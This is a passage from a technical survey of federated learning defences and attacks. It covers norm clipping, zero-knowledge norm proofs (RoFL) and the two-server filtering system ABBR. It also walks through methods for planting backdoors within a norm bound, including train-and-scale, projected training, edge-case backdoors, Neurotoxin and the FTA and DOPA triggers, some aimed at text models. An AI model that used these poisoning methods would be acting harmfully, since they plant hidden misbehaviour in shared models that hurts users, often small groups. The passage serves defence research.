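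The server could rule this out by setting $B = C/\sqrt{D}$, which is about 0.014 for the digit network with $C = 3$. But an honest update that changes a few parameters a lot would then lose most of those changes. If a client cuts only the entries that are too large, the update's direction also changes slightly, which never happens under L2 clipping. Lycklama and colleagues say L2 bounds are so common in robustness research partly because they allow some parameters to change more than others. The main advantage of the L∞ norm is that a client can prove efficiently that it has kept to the bound.

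### Checking a norm the server cannot see

RoFL, Lycklama and colleagues' system, leaves the clipping to the clients and makes each one prove that it has kept to the bound. A round works as follows:

1. The server announces the bound. Each client trains, clips its update and rounds the entries to small whole numbers, typically of 8 bits.
2. The client sends a commitment to each entry. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later.
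3. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the committed numbers satisfy the bound without revealing anything else about them.
4. The server checks the proofs and discards any update whose proof fails.
5. The server combines the remaining commitments and recovers the sum of the updates.

The last step works because the commitments add up. Let $d_{k,j}$ be entry $j$ of client $k$'s rounded update and $r_{k,j}$ the random mask that hides it. With two public elements $g$ and $h$ of a suitable mathematical group, the client sends the pair

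$$\big(g^{d_{k,j}} h^{r_{k,j}},\ g^{r_{k,j}}\big)$$

Multiplying the first parts over all clients gives $g$ to the power of the summed entries, times $h$ to the power of the summed masks. The server learns the sum of the masks from secure aggregation, so it can divide out the second factor. It must then find the exponent of $g$. This is infeasible for arbitrary exponents, which keeps the commitments secure, but easy here because the sum is a fairly small whole number.

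The second part of the pair guards against clients that corrupt the total by supplying inconsistent masks. If the masks don't match, the server abandons the round and starts again with other clients. This protects the model, but it lets a malicious client waste everyone's time by forcing a restart.

For an L∞ bound, the client proves that each entry lies in the permitted range. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that can merge the range proofs for all entries into one. For $D$ entries of $b$ bits, the merged proof has $2(\log_2 b + \log_2 D) + 4$ group elements, which is only 46 for 262,144 entries of 8 bits.

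An L2 bound takes more work. The client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is below $C^2$. These proofs alone would be unsafe because the arithmetic wraps around to zero at a large number, so a malicious client could choose an entry large enough to make the sum of squares wrap around to a small value. RoFL therefore also requires a range proof for every entry, so an L2 check includes an L∞ check.

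### What the proofs cost

On a machine with 16 virtual processors, a client took 157 seconds to prove an L2 bound for 262,000 parameters and 154 seconds to prove an L∞ bound. On a machine with two, it took 514 and 477 seconds. The server spent another 19 to 20 seconds on each client. Each client uploaded 75 MB for the L2 bound and 51 MB for the L∞ bound, which is 72 and 48 times the size of the unprotected update. The merged range proof is tiny, but the commitments and the proofs that they are well formed grow with the number of parameters.

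Lycklama and colleagues reduce this overhead in a different way for each norm. For L∞ bounds, the server checks only a random sample of entries, which it picks after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the entries break the bound, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all, however large the model is. For 262,000 parameters, sampling cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds. Sampling could miss an attacker who changes only a handful of entries, but in their tests, an attacker who enlarged only the biggest entries had to push more than 2% of them over the bound to succeed.

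Sampling is unsafe for L2 bounds because one oversized entry can make the sum of squares wrap around. For these bounds, the researchers instead shrink the update by training the model in a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The table gives the time per round with 48 clients. The researchers extrapolated the times for full checks on the two largest models.

| Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | L2, full | L2, subspace | L∞, full | L∞, sampled |
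|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 26 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| 62,000 | 2 s | 280 s | 53 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s | 208 s | 2,216 s | 131 s |
| 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s | – | 5,386 s | 1,114 s |

Sampled proofs lengthened the round by only about a quarter for the largest model, a text generator, because training it took so long. Sampling does not reduce traffic, which stayed at 24 to 25 times that of secure aggregation alone. With full L2 checks, traffic was 36 to 37 times as high as with secure aggregation alone. Training in a subspace cut this to between 5 and 10 times, but it lowered the 273,000-parameter model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, whereas sampled L∞ checks lowered it only to 0.85.

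The server can save more time by starting the next round while still verifying the last one, and going back a round if a proof fails. This made training 39% faster for the 273,000-parameter model and 18% faster for the text generator.

All of these models are small. If proof time and upload size keep growing in proportion to the number of parameters, a full L2 proof for 11 million parameters would take the stronger client 1.8 hours and require an upload of about 3 GB in every round. Lee and colleagues say modern neural networks typically have more than $2^{30}$ parameters, or about a billion. At that size, the proof would take a week and the upload would exceed 300 GB, so RoFL would need far stronger compression than the experiments used.

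### Two servers instead of one

Other systems avoid client proofs by splitting each update between two servers. Each part looks random by itself, but the servers can compute on the parts together without revealing the update to either. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes ABBR, a system with this design that filters out suspicious updates and then clips some of the rest.

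To save work, the servers first project every update onto a much smaller number of random dimensions, for instance 1,599 when a round has 10 clients. This roughly preserves lengths and distances, and the servers can do it without exchanging any data. They estimate the norms from the projected updates, but clip and average the full-size updates. The clients must not know the projection before they submit, because an attacker who knew it could construct a very long update that becomes short after projection.

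ABBR has an unusual clipping rule that leaves an update unchanged if its norm is at most the median but shrinks a longer one to the smallest norm in the round. Zhang and colleagues reason that a malicious update clipped only to the median could still be longer than many honest ones. Their experiments support the rule against the attacks they tried, but an attacker can easily manipulate the minimum. If one client submits an update close to zero, every accepted update above the median shrinks almost to zero too. A second malicious client could then keep its update at full length by holding the norm just below the median. Clipping to the median would avoid this problem.

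The savings in ABBR come mostly from the filtering, which compares updates pairwise. For $n$ clients and $D$ parameters, computing every norm takes about $nD$ multiplications, while computing every pairwise distance takes about $n(n-1)D/2$. With 32 clients, the distances take 15.5 times as many multiplications, and the ratio grows with the number of clients. Zhang and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, a defence that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, with 32 clients and a network of 11 million parameters. Projection cut the time for one round of private filtering from about 14,800 seconds to about 130, and the traffic between the servers from about 16,000 GB to less than 4 GB.

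Norm checks have another advantage that projection cannot remove. An update's norm depends only on that update, so the client can prove that it is within the bound. A client cannot prove how far its update is from another client's hidden update, so someone has to compute on both. In a two-server system, the servers do this, and privacy depends on them not colluding. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with companies that organisations have struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. A norm bound needs only one server, which makes it easier to deploy despite the overhead of the proofs.

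## Attacks that train within the bound

Even a perfectly enforced bound limits only the length of an update, so an attacker can stay within it and still choose the direction. Some attackers train a malicious update as usual and then rescale it to fit. Others train under the constraint, searching for the most damaging update the bound allows. Clipping stopped an attack of this second kind in an influential 2019 experiment, but a single malicious client evaded it in a more recent one.

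### Rescaling an update

Shortening an oversized update to length $C$ gets it past a server that rejects oversized updates, but gains nothing against a server that clips, because that server would shorten it to $C$ anyway. Under clipping, rescaling helps the attacker only if the update is shorter than $C$. With a bound of 3, an attacker can multiply an update of norm 0.6 by five and push the model five times as far. The updates for the word-prediction backdoors described earlier had norms of about 0.3 to 1.1 before boosting, so a bound of 3 would let the attacker multiply them by a factor of roughly 3 to 10.

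The attacker needs to know the bound only if the server rejects updates that exceed it or if clients clip their own updates, as in RoFL. If the server does the clipping, the attacker can send an update that exceeds the bound and let the server scale it down.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the rescaling method train-and-scale. The attacker trains a backdoored model $w^*$ until it converges, with no limit on its distance from the current model $w$, and then multiplies the difference $w^* - w$ by $C/\|w^* - w\|$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed the method for use against servers that try to detect anomalous updates by their size, but it works the same way against a norm bound.

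### Choosing a better direction

The straight line towards $w^*$ is not always the best direction for a short step. Imagine a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and suppose the attacker's loss, which covers both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy, is

$$\tfrac12\big(10(x-3)^2 + (y-4)^2\big)$$

The current model is at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 53, and the backdoored model is 5 away at $(3,4)$. As in the earlier example, the attacker can move the model by 0.1 in a round. Moving straight towards $(3,4)$ lowers the loss by 2.1, while moving mostly along $x$, where the loss is steeper, lowers it by 3.0. An attacker with a single round would therefore prefer the second direction.

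The choice is less clear for an attacker that participates in every round. If honest updates cancel out, an attacker that just rescales its update moves the model in a straight line and reaches the backdoored model in 50 rounds. An attacker that takes the best short step each round gets a lower loss for most of that time, but its path is curved and takes about 60 rounds to reach the same point.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' other method, constrain-and-scale, trains with a penalty for looking suspicious. The attacker minimises

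$$\lambda\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on ordinary and backdoor examples together, $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how anomalous the model would look to the server, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Against a norm bound, $L_{\text{ano}}$ can simply be the distance from the current model. The attacker stops training once the backdoor works well enough, then boosts the update. The penalty discourages long updates but does not rule them out, so the boosted update may still exceed the bound.

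Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that train-and-scale works better than constrain-and-scale against detectors that check only the size of the weights. They reason that unconstrained training increases the weights that matter most for the backdoor, which makes the later scaling less important. Constrain-and-scale works better against more sophisticated detectors, such as those that compare the directions of models.

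Staying close to the current model also has a drawback for the attacker. In the photograph experiments, the attacker used half the honest learning rate and cut it tenfold after every two passes over the data, to find a backdoored model nearby. Most of the models closest to the one it found did not contain the backdoor. When honest clients resumed training with their higher learning rate, backdoor accuracy fell before rising again. A higher learning rate for the attacker would have prevented the drop, but it might have made the update more conspicuous.

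### Projected training

Projected gradient descent turns the soft penalty into a hard limit. Sun and colleagues chose the limit so that the attacker's update still fits the bound after boosting. With a boost factor of $n/\eta$, the attacker may move at most

$$r = \frac{C}{n/\eta} = \frac{\eta C}{n}$$

from the current model during its own training. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker starts from the current model $w$ and trains for a few passes on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples.
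2. If the resulting model is further than $r$ from $w$, the attacker pulls it back along a straight line to a distance of $r$.
3. It repeats these two steps several times.
4. It multiplies the difference from $w$ by $n/\eta$ and sends the result, whose norm is at most $C$.

The server's averaging cancels the boost, as in model replacement. Projected training therefore searches for the best model reachable in a single round, which corresponds to the best short step in the example above.

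*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested projected training with and without this final boost. Without it, the attacker trains inside a ball about as large as the bound and submits the result unscaled. Either way, the attacker can send an update of length $C$, so the server may move the model equally far. The boosted attacker chooses the update's direction by optimising a model that the server could reach in one round, whereas the unboosted attacker optimises a model $n/\eta$ times further away and relies on repeated rounds to approach it.

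The table shows the settings that Wang and colleagues used against clipping. The last column assumes that all clients hold equal amounts of data.

| Task | Clients per round | Bound $C$ | Radius, unboosted | Radius, boosted | Length after boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

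On the digits, the boosted update appears to be far longer than the bound, even allowing for the attacker's somewhat larger dataset. The server would have clipped it to length 2, which does little to weaken the attack because clipping keeps the update's direction. On the tweets, the attacker's update was only a fifteenth of the permitted length.

Wang and colleagues had one attacker take part in every tenth round and found that both versions got past clipping on all three tasks once they had tuned the radius carefully. Projecting once every ten training steps worked better than projecting after every step. Plain data poisoning, in which the malicious client ran the prescribed training on a doctored dataset without trying to limit the length of its update, also got past clipping. Clipping slowed this attack, but the backdoor still built up over repeated rounds. All these attacks targeted rare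 inputs that honest clients did not hold, which made the attacker's job easier.

### An experiment in which clipping worked

The main evidence for clipping comes from Sun and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with roughly 100 images per writer. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers. Each client made five passes over its data with a learning rate of 0.1, and the server's learning rate was 1.

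The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens as ones, but only sevens written by certain people. Sun and colleagues count each of these writers as one backdoor task because each has a different handwriting style. With 30 tasks, the attacker had about 300 training images. Unlike in the earlier backdoor experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labeled sevens by the same writers.

The study varied three things. The first was the attacker's share of all clients, either 3.3% (about 112 writers) or 0.33% (about 11). The researchers compared the two shares for an attacker that ignored the norm and for one that used projected training to stay within a bound of 10. In both cases, success depended heavily on the share, and the attack did worse once the share fell below 1%. They concluded that an attacker needs many malicious clients for reasonable success, even without a defence.

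Sun and colleagues then kept the bound at 10 and gave the attacker 10, 20, 30 or 50 backdoor tasks. The attack became harder as the number of tasks grew. They suggest this is because a network of fixed size has more trouble learning many exceptions without losing accuracy on everything else, and because honest clients hold more examples that correct the backdoor.

Finally, they compared bounds of 3, 5 and 10 against one malicious client in every round. These bounds limited the attacker's training to distances of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 from the current model. Even the bound of 3 left nearly all honest updates unchanged, since few had norms above 2.

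Only the bound of 3 stopped the backdoor, and it had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5, only two thirds larger, was not enough by itself.

Sun and colleagues conclude only that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks". They tested the bound of 3 only at the 3.3% share, so the study does not show whether that bound would work at a larger share.

### An experiment in which clipping failed

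Fenaux and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their CIFAR-10 experiment with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. They used a ResNet18, a standard image network, and divided the photographs at random among the clients. The attacker's trigger, which could be added to any photograph, was either a small pixel pattern or a pattern blended into the image. Against clipping, the malicious clients simply rescaled their updates to the bound.

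The table gives the attack success rate in per cent at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Malicious clients of 20 | Pixel pattern, no defence | Pixel pattern, clipping | Blended, no defence | Blended, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.62 | 90.49 | 87.60 | 99.08 |
| 2 | 99.94 | 99.93 | 100.00 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 99.99 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 8 | 99.99 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

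Clipping noticeably weakened the attack only when a single malicious client used the pixel pattern, and even then the backdoor worked nine times out of ten. With the blended pattern, a single malicious client did better against clipping than against no defence. The rescaling may have lengthened the malicious update while clipping shortened some of the honest ones, which would increase the malicious client's share of the average.

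Ordinary accuracy was also higher with clipping. Under the pixel-pattern attack by one client, it was 87.93%, compared with 83.02% without a defence. The backdoor therefore got through without making the model visibly worse, and accuracy alone would have given the server's operator no reason to suspect an attack.

The attack on clipping is one case of a general method, in which the attacker finds the largest update in the direction of the backdoor that the defence still accepts. Fenaux and colleagues applied the same method to other defences. Krum, for example, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so the attacker moves its update towards the honest ones until Krum selects it. A single malicious client reached 96.94% success with the pixel pattern.

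Median-of-means withstood a single malicious client better than clipping did, but neither defence stopped two. Median-of-means divides the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group and takes the median of the group averages for every parameter. With the pixel pattern, one malicious client achieved only 5.89% against it, but two achieved 99.81%.

Fenaux and colleagues' survey of earlier work describes other kinds of adaptive attack. Some attackers adjust their settings using the measurements the defence relies on, some optimise for several goals at once, and some disconnect and reconnect in response to the defence. Such attacks are probably more useful against defences that compare clients than against clipping, where the attacker only has to keep the update's norm within the bound.

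### Why the results differ

The table compares Sun and colleagues' test of the bound of 3 with Fenaux and colleagues' test of a single malicious client. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Sun and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of each round | 3.3% | 5% |
| What the attacker knows | The bound and the boost factor | The bound and all honest updates |
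| How it trains | Projection, then boosting | Ordinary training, then rescaling |
| Backdoor | Sevens by chosen writers | A pattern added to any photograph |
| Correctly labelled counter-examples | Honest clients may hold them | Honest data do not contain the pattern |
| Bound | 3, with most honest norms below 2 | Not stated |
| Result | Clipping stopped the backdoor | 90.49% success |

The attackers' knowledge can't explain much of the difference between Fenaux and colleagues' results and Sun and colleagues' results. Fenaux and colleagues let their attacker see every honest update before it submits its own, but they point out that the attacker needs only the threshold to defeat norm bounding. Sun and colleagues' attacker also knew the threshold.

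A more sophisticated training method cannot explain the difference either, since the simpler method succeeded. Projection may have hindered Sun and colleagues' attacker, which had to find a working backdoor within a distance of 0.1 in every round, while rescaling lets an attacker aim at a more distant model and approach it gradually. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this was not decisive, because both kinds of projected training succeeded in their tests.

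The share of malicious clients could matter more than it appears to, because over many rounds the attacker's total push is proportional to that share times the bound. A 5% share under a bound of 3 allows as much total push as a 3.3% share under a bound of 4.5. A bound of 4.5 falls between the bound of 3 that worked in Sun and colleagues' study and the bound of 5 that did not, so an attacker with 5% of the clients might have got past their defence as well.

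The missing bound makes the comparison harder. If Fenaux and colleagues set it well above the typical honest norm, rescaling would have given their attacker a large advantage over each honest client, and a tighter bound might have stopped the attack. They tried a range of bounds with eight malicious clients out of 20. The attack succeeded at every bound, and tighter ones only delayed it while lowering the model's accuracy by up to 20%. Eight attackers can push the model eight times as far as one, so this test does not show whether a tight bound would stop a single attacker.

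The backdoor itself is the most convincing explanation. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest clients could train on the same sevens that the attacker wanted the model to misread, and training on the correct labels weakened the backdoor. The attacker also had to make the model distinguish some writers' sevens from others'. A fixed pattern is much easier for the model to learn, and it never appears in honest clients' data, so nothing in that data directly contradicts what the attacker teaches the model.

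Wang and colleagues' digit experiment supports this explanation. It had the same number of writers and clients per round as Sun and colleagues' study, but its bound was 2 instead of 3, and a malicious client took part in every tenth round instead of every round. With clients weighted equally, the attacker could push the model only a fifteenth as far per round on average, yet it still planted the backdoor. The attacker targeted sevens from old Swedish church records, written in a style absent from honest clients' data.

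The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues used a different network and started from a model that was already 88% accurate. They also tested the effect of counter-examples more directly, by giving honest clients some of the targeted inputs with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five of their tasks as honest clients received more of these inputs, but it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of them. A bound that protects the model's behaviour on common inputs may therefore do little for inputs that honest clients rarely or never see.

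## Backdoors that need only small updates

How far an attacker can move the model depends on how strongly honest clients pull it back. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let $B_t$ be the distance the model has moved towards the backdoored model after $t$ rounds, and let $a$ be the attacker's push per round. Suppose honest training undoes a share $u$ of the accumulated distance each time:

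$$B_{t+1} = (1-u)\,B_t + a$$

The distance levels off at $a/u$. In the running example, the attacker pushes the model by 0.1 per round and the backdoored model is 5 away. If honest clients undo 10% of the distance per round, it levels off at 1. If they undo 1%, it would level off at 10, so the attacker passes 5 after 69 rounds. The attack fails if $u$ is above 2%.

A tighter bound lowers $a$, which helps the server until the bound reaches the length of honest updates. Below that point the server shortens the honest corrections too, so $u$ also falls and the ratio of $a$ to $u$ hardly changes. The backdoor then takes longer to build up but ends up about as strong.

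An attacker limited to small updates can therefore try to lower $u$ by targeting inputs that honest clients lack or weights that they seldom change. It can also choose a backdoor that requires a smaller change to the current model.

### Edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues built their attack on rare inputs, which they call edge cases. A set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ is a $p$-edge-case set if

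$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

where $P_X$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs and $p$ is a small positive number. The definition puts no condition on the label $y$, so the attacker can choose any answer. It excludes $p = 0$ because inputs that never occur are easier to detect than rare ones.

The attacker can estimate how rare its examples are. It runs ordinary examples through the network, records the values in the second-to-last layer and fits a mixture of Gaussians to them, with one cluster per class. The fitted mixture gives a probability density for any new example. The sevens from Swedish church records had a far lower density than ordinary handwritten digits.

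Wang and colleagues assembled such sets for five tasks.

| Task | Total clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | Sevens from Swedish church records | One |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
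| Next word, Reddit | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

The attacker's training sets are small. For the planes, the researchers downloaded 245 photographs, kept 196 for training and rotated them to get 784. For the tweets, the attacker had 200 examples.

Wang and colleagues' backdoor got past clipping on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the digits and the tweets with one malicious client in every tenth round. Malicious clients therefore made up 1% of those selected on the photographs and tweets and 0.33% on the digits. They plot the backdoor's success rates and the model's ordinary accuracy as curves without stating the values, so we can't compare them precisely with results for other attacks. In separate tests without a defence, Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's share of all clients from 0.5% to 5% and concluded that 0.5% to 1% is enough.

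The bound of 2 on the photographs was probably loose. Against defences that compare clients with one another, the attacker had to keep its updates shorter than the limit of 2 it used against clipping, because at 2 they stood out from the honest ones. Honest updates must therefore have been shorter than the bound, which left room for a malicious client to send a longer one. The experiment shows that clipping can fail on rare inputs, but a tighter bound might have done better.

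The mix of training data also affects the length of the update. Training only on rare examples moves the model a long way, but including too few of them leaves the backdoor weak. In the digit task, the attacker mixed 66 Swedish sevens with 100 ordinary images.

Wang and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack. They tested wider and narrower versions of the photograph network, and the backdoor was easier to insert in the wide one. In the tweet network, they varied layer sizes from 25 to 200 units, and the attack became harder below 100. Using a smaller model is a weak defence, however, because it also does worse on ordinary inputs.

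Backdoors on natural rare inputs affect few users by design. Wang and colleagues stress that the harm falls disproportionately on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or clothing. An attacker who wants to change the model's answer on any input they choose needs a trigger they can add to that input.

### How the norm relates to adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Under certain conditions, if an input has an adversarial example, a small change to the model causes the same mistake on the unaltered input.

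The proof changes the weights $W$ of a single layer in a fully connected network. Let $h_j$ be the values that enter this layer for example $j$, and let $\tilde h_j$ be the values that enter it for the adversarially altered version. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights such that

$$\Delta h_j = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad \Delta h_j = W(\tilde h_j - h_j) \ \text{ for rare ones}$$

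The first condition keeps the model's output on ordinary examples exactly the same. The second makes the changed layer's output for a rare input match the original layer's output for the altered version of that input, so the later layers make the same mistake they would have made on the altered version.

Suppose there are $q$ rare examples, each of which an alteration shorter than $\varepsilon$ would turn into the attacker's class. If no weight matrix has a norm above 1, the smallest $\Delta$ that meets both conditions satisfies

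$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{q}}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that has the vectors $h_j$ as its rows. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 100 rare examples and $\rho = 10$, the change has a norm of at most 0.5. Wang and colleagues state the result for the operator norm, but the same steps also bound the L2 norm, which is the one the server clips.

The theorem also suggests why rare inputs make good targets. Take a rare example $i$ and an ordinary example $j$, and subtract one condition from the other:

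$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|W(\tilde h_i - h_i)\|}{\|h_i - h_j\|}$$

An attacker can change the answer for an unusual input with a smaller update, because there are no similar inputs whose answers must stay the same. Suppose the attacker has to change the layer's output for the rare input by 1 without changing it for ordinary examples. If some ordinary example differs from the rare input by only 0.1 at this layer, the weights must change by at least 10. If the nearest ordinary example is 10 away, a change of 0.1 may be enough.

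The theorem's conditions limit how far it applies to real systems. The upper bound requires the vectors $h_j$ to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. Covering all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would require a layer with at least 50,000 inputs. An attacker could meet the condition for a few hundred of its own examples, but then nothing guarantees that the model still works on everyone else's. The value of $\rho$ can also be so small that the upper bound allows almost any change. The lower bound covers only backdoors that leave ordinary outputs exactly unchanged, but a real attacker can accept small errors.

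Wang and colleagues also show that checking whether a network gives the correct answer on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. They construct a backdoor confined to an exponentially small part of the input space, which a gradient-based search would almost certainly miss. A server therefore can't count on finding an edge-case backdoor after training if clipping fails to keep it out.

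### The same bound on common and rare inputs

Lycklama and colleagues attacked common and rare inputs on the same networks under the same norm bound, a comparison that earlier studies lacked. The common inputs were ordinary sevens handwritten by 30 people and photographs of green cars. For the rare inputs, they reused the Swedish sevens and the Southwest planes. One malicious client took part in every round.

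| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of each round | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Common inputs, no bound | Above 95% success | Above 80% success |
| Fixed bound that stopped the common-input attack | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Bound at 1.5 times the median norm | 0.24–0.86 | 1.96–2.81 |
| Common inputs under the median-based bound | Below 10% throughout | Below 10% throughout |
| Rare inputs under the median-based bound | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |

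The median-based bound stayed below the fixed bounds that had already stopped the attack on common inputs, but the rare backdoors still succeeded, although slowly. With equal weights, the attacker could push either model by at most about 0.03 per round, so its pushes added up to no more than about 2.2 on the digits and 14 on the photographs by the time success reached 50%. The common-input backdoors never succeeded under the same limit.

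An extreme test used images of random noise as the target. The model learned the attacker's labels for them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. Plain data poisoning worked about as well as model poisoning on the noise. On the rare inputs it was still effective, but less so than model poisoning.

The most convincing test added an artificial pixel pattern to the common inputs. Under the median-based bound, the pattern raised the attack's success by more than 85% on the digits and more than 25% on the photographs. The underlying images and the bound had not changed, so the pattern must account for the difference. This result fits the experiment by Fenaux and colleagues, in which a single client planted a pixel-pattern backdoor despite clipping.

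Lycklama and colleagues explain these results by how models learn rare data. Natural image and text datasets contain many small groups of unusual examples, such as cars photographed from odd angles, which together make up a significant part of the data. A model can't learn the right answer for such a group from the common examples, so it has to memorise the group's few examples. An honest client with the only pictures of an unusual plane teaches the model this way, as does an attacker with mislabelled pictures of the plane, and both send updates of ordinary length. A bound tight enough to stop the attacker would therefore also hinder honest clients with unusual data.

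This supports the earlier explanation of why Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion about clipping from Wang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' attacker could outweigh honest clients' corrections only by scaling up its updates, and clipping at 3 prevented this. Wang and colleagues' attacker faced little or no correction, so small updates over many rounds were enough.

The line between common and rare inputs isn't always clear, however. Lycklama and colleagues count green cars as common, yet in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' original experiment only the attacker held the 30 photographs of them. Protection seems to depend on whether honest training on similar inputs carries over to the ones the attacker targets. Honest clients hold thousands of pictures of other cars, and training on those probably helps the model to recognise a green one. A defender who wants to know which inputs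 a bound protects would have to estimate this effect, because counting examples doesn't measure it.

### Avoiding what honest clients will undo

An attacker set on a common input can try to reduce the corrections by choosing its update more carefully. Neurotoxin, published in 2022, does this by avoiding the weights that honest clients change most. As Lycklama and colleagues describe and configure it, the attack works as follows:

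1. The attacker compares the current global model with the one from the previous round and finds the 5% of weights that changed the most.
2. It trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, but resets its changes to those weights to zero.
3. It scales the resulting update to fit the bound and sends it.

The restriction helps the backdoor last, because honest clients mostly train other weights and leave it in place. It may weaken the immediate effect of each update, since the best direction for the backdoor may involve the excluded weights. In the formula above, Neurotoxin lowers $u$ and may slightly lower the useful part of $a$.

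Neurotoxin makes backdoors last longer when the server doesn't clip. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, attackers poisoned a clothing classifier for at most 100 rounds and then stopped. After 500 rounds of training, Neurotoxin's backdoor still worked about 82% of the time, compared with 12% for an ordinary backdoor.

With Anticipate, also from 2022, the attacker tries to predict the corrections by simulating the coming rounds at each step of its own training. This requires computing gradients through all the simulated rounds. Lycklama and colleagues simulated five rounds for the digits and nine for the photographs. The accuracy of the prediction is limited by how well the attacker can estimate the honest clients' data.

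Neither method overcame a tight bound on common inputs. Lycklama and colleagues compared both with projected training, and all three failed at 1.5 times the median norm and under fixed bounds of 1.0 and 5.0. Under the fixed bounds, their backdoor accuracies were less than ten percentage points apart. Differences appeared only at 15 times the median, a bound that was far too loose. There, projected training did best on the digits and Neurotoxin did best on the photographs. At least in these tests, the choice of target mattered much more than how the update was constructed.

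### Letting the trigger do more of the work

An attacker that can alter inputs has another way to keep its updates small, which is to design a trigger that the model already finds misleading. Let $f(w, x)$ be the log-odds of the attacker's answer for parameters $w$ and input $x$. If the attacker changes the input by $\delta$ as well as the parameters by $v$, the earlier approximation for small changes gains a second term:

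$$f(w+v,\ x+\delta) - f(w, x) \approx \nabla_w f \cdot v + \nabla_x f \cdot \delta$$

Clipping limits the length of the update $v$ but doesn't affect the trigger $\delta$, which the attacker adds to an input after training. Suppose the backdoor needs to raise the log-odds by 8. If the trigger alone raises them by 6, the updates only have to add the remaining 2, a quarter of what they would have to add if the trigger had no effect of its own.

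The attack that Qiao and colleagues call FTA trains a second neural network, a generator, to produce a separate trigger for every image. The altered image is

$$T(x) = x + g(x), \qquad \|g(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $g$ is the generator and $\epsilon$ limits how visible the trigger is. A malicious client first holds the global model fixed and trains the generator until the altered images look like the target class to the model. Then it holds the generator fixed and trains the model on ordinary and altered images together. If the server selects the client again, it continues training the generator against the new global model. Because the altered images already share internal features with the target class, the model can reuse connections it has learned instead of forming new ones.

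An attacker can make up for a smaller trigger with a larger update, or the reverse, only up to a point. When Qiao and colleagues kept shrinking the trigger, the attack's success rate eventually fell almost to zero on three of their tasks.

In tests of FTA, the server set the bound in every round to a trimmed mean of the update norms, which kept it close to the length of a typical honest update. Ten clients took part in each round, at most one of them malicious. This bound seriously weakened earlier attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. FTA was the most successful attack on all three datasets, and clipping weakened it less than it weakened the others.

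On a fourth task, FEMNIST (handwritten characters), the earlier attacks also succeeded, and FTA ended at a similar level, above 98%. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to longer honest updates, whose average norm in round 10 was 1.2, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. At a server rate of 1, a malicious client matching these norms could move the model by about 0.12 per round on FEMNIST and 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST. But longer honest updates also make stronger corrections, so the norm can't be the whole explanation. Timing may explain as much, because the attack on FEMNIST started after the model had begun to converge, while the attacks on the other tasks started at the beginning of training, when honest updates agree with one another and readily overwrite a backdoor.

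*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works with far fewer opportunities. The trigger is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of a photograph. To design it, the malicious client makes several copies of the global model, three by default, and trains each on a different part of its data with a different learning rate. The copies simulate the different ways honest clients might change the model. The client then adjusts the pixels until the patch works on all the copies, taking larger steps when similar changes to the patch suit every copy. Finally, it trains on poisoned data as in ordinary data poisoning, without boosting its update or needing to know the bound.

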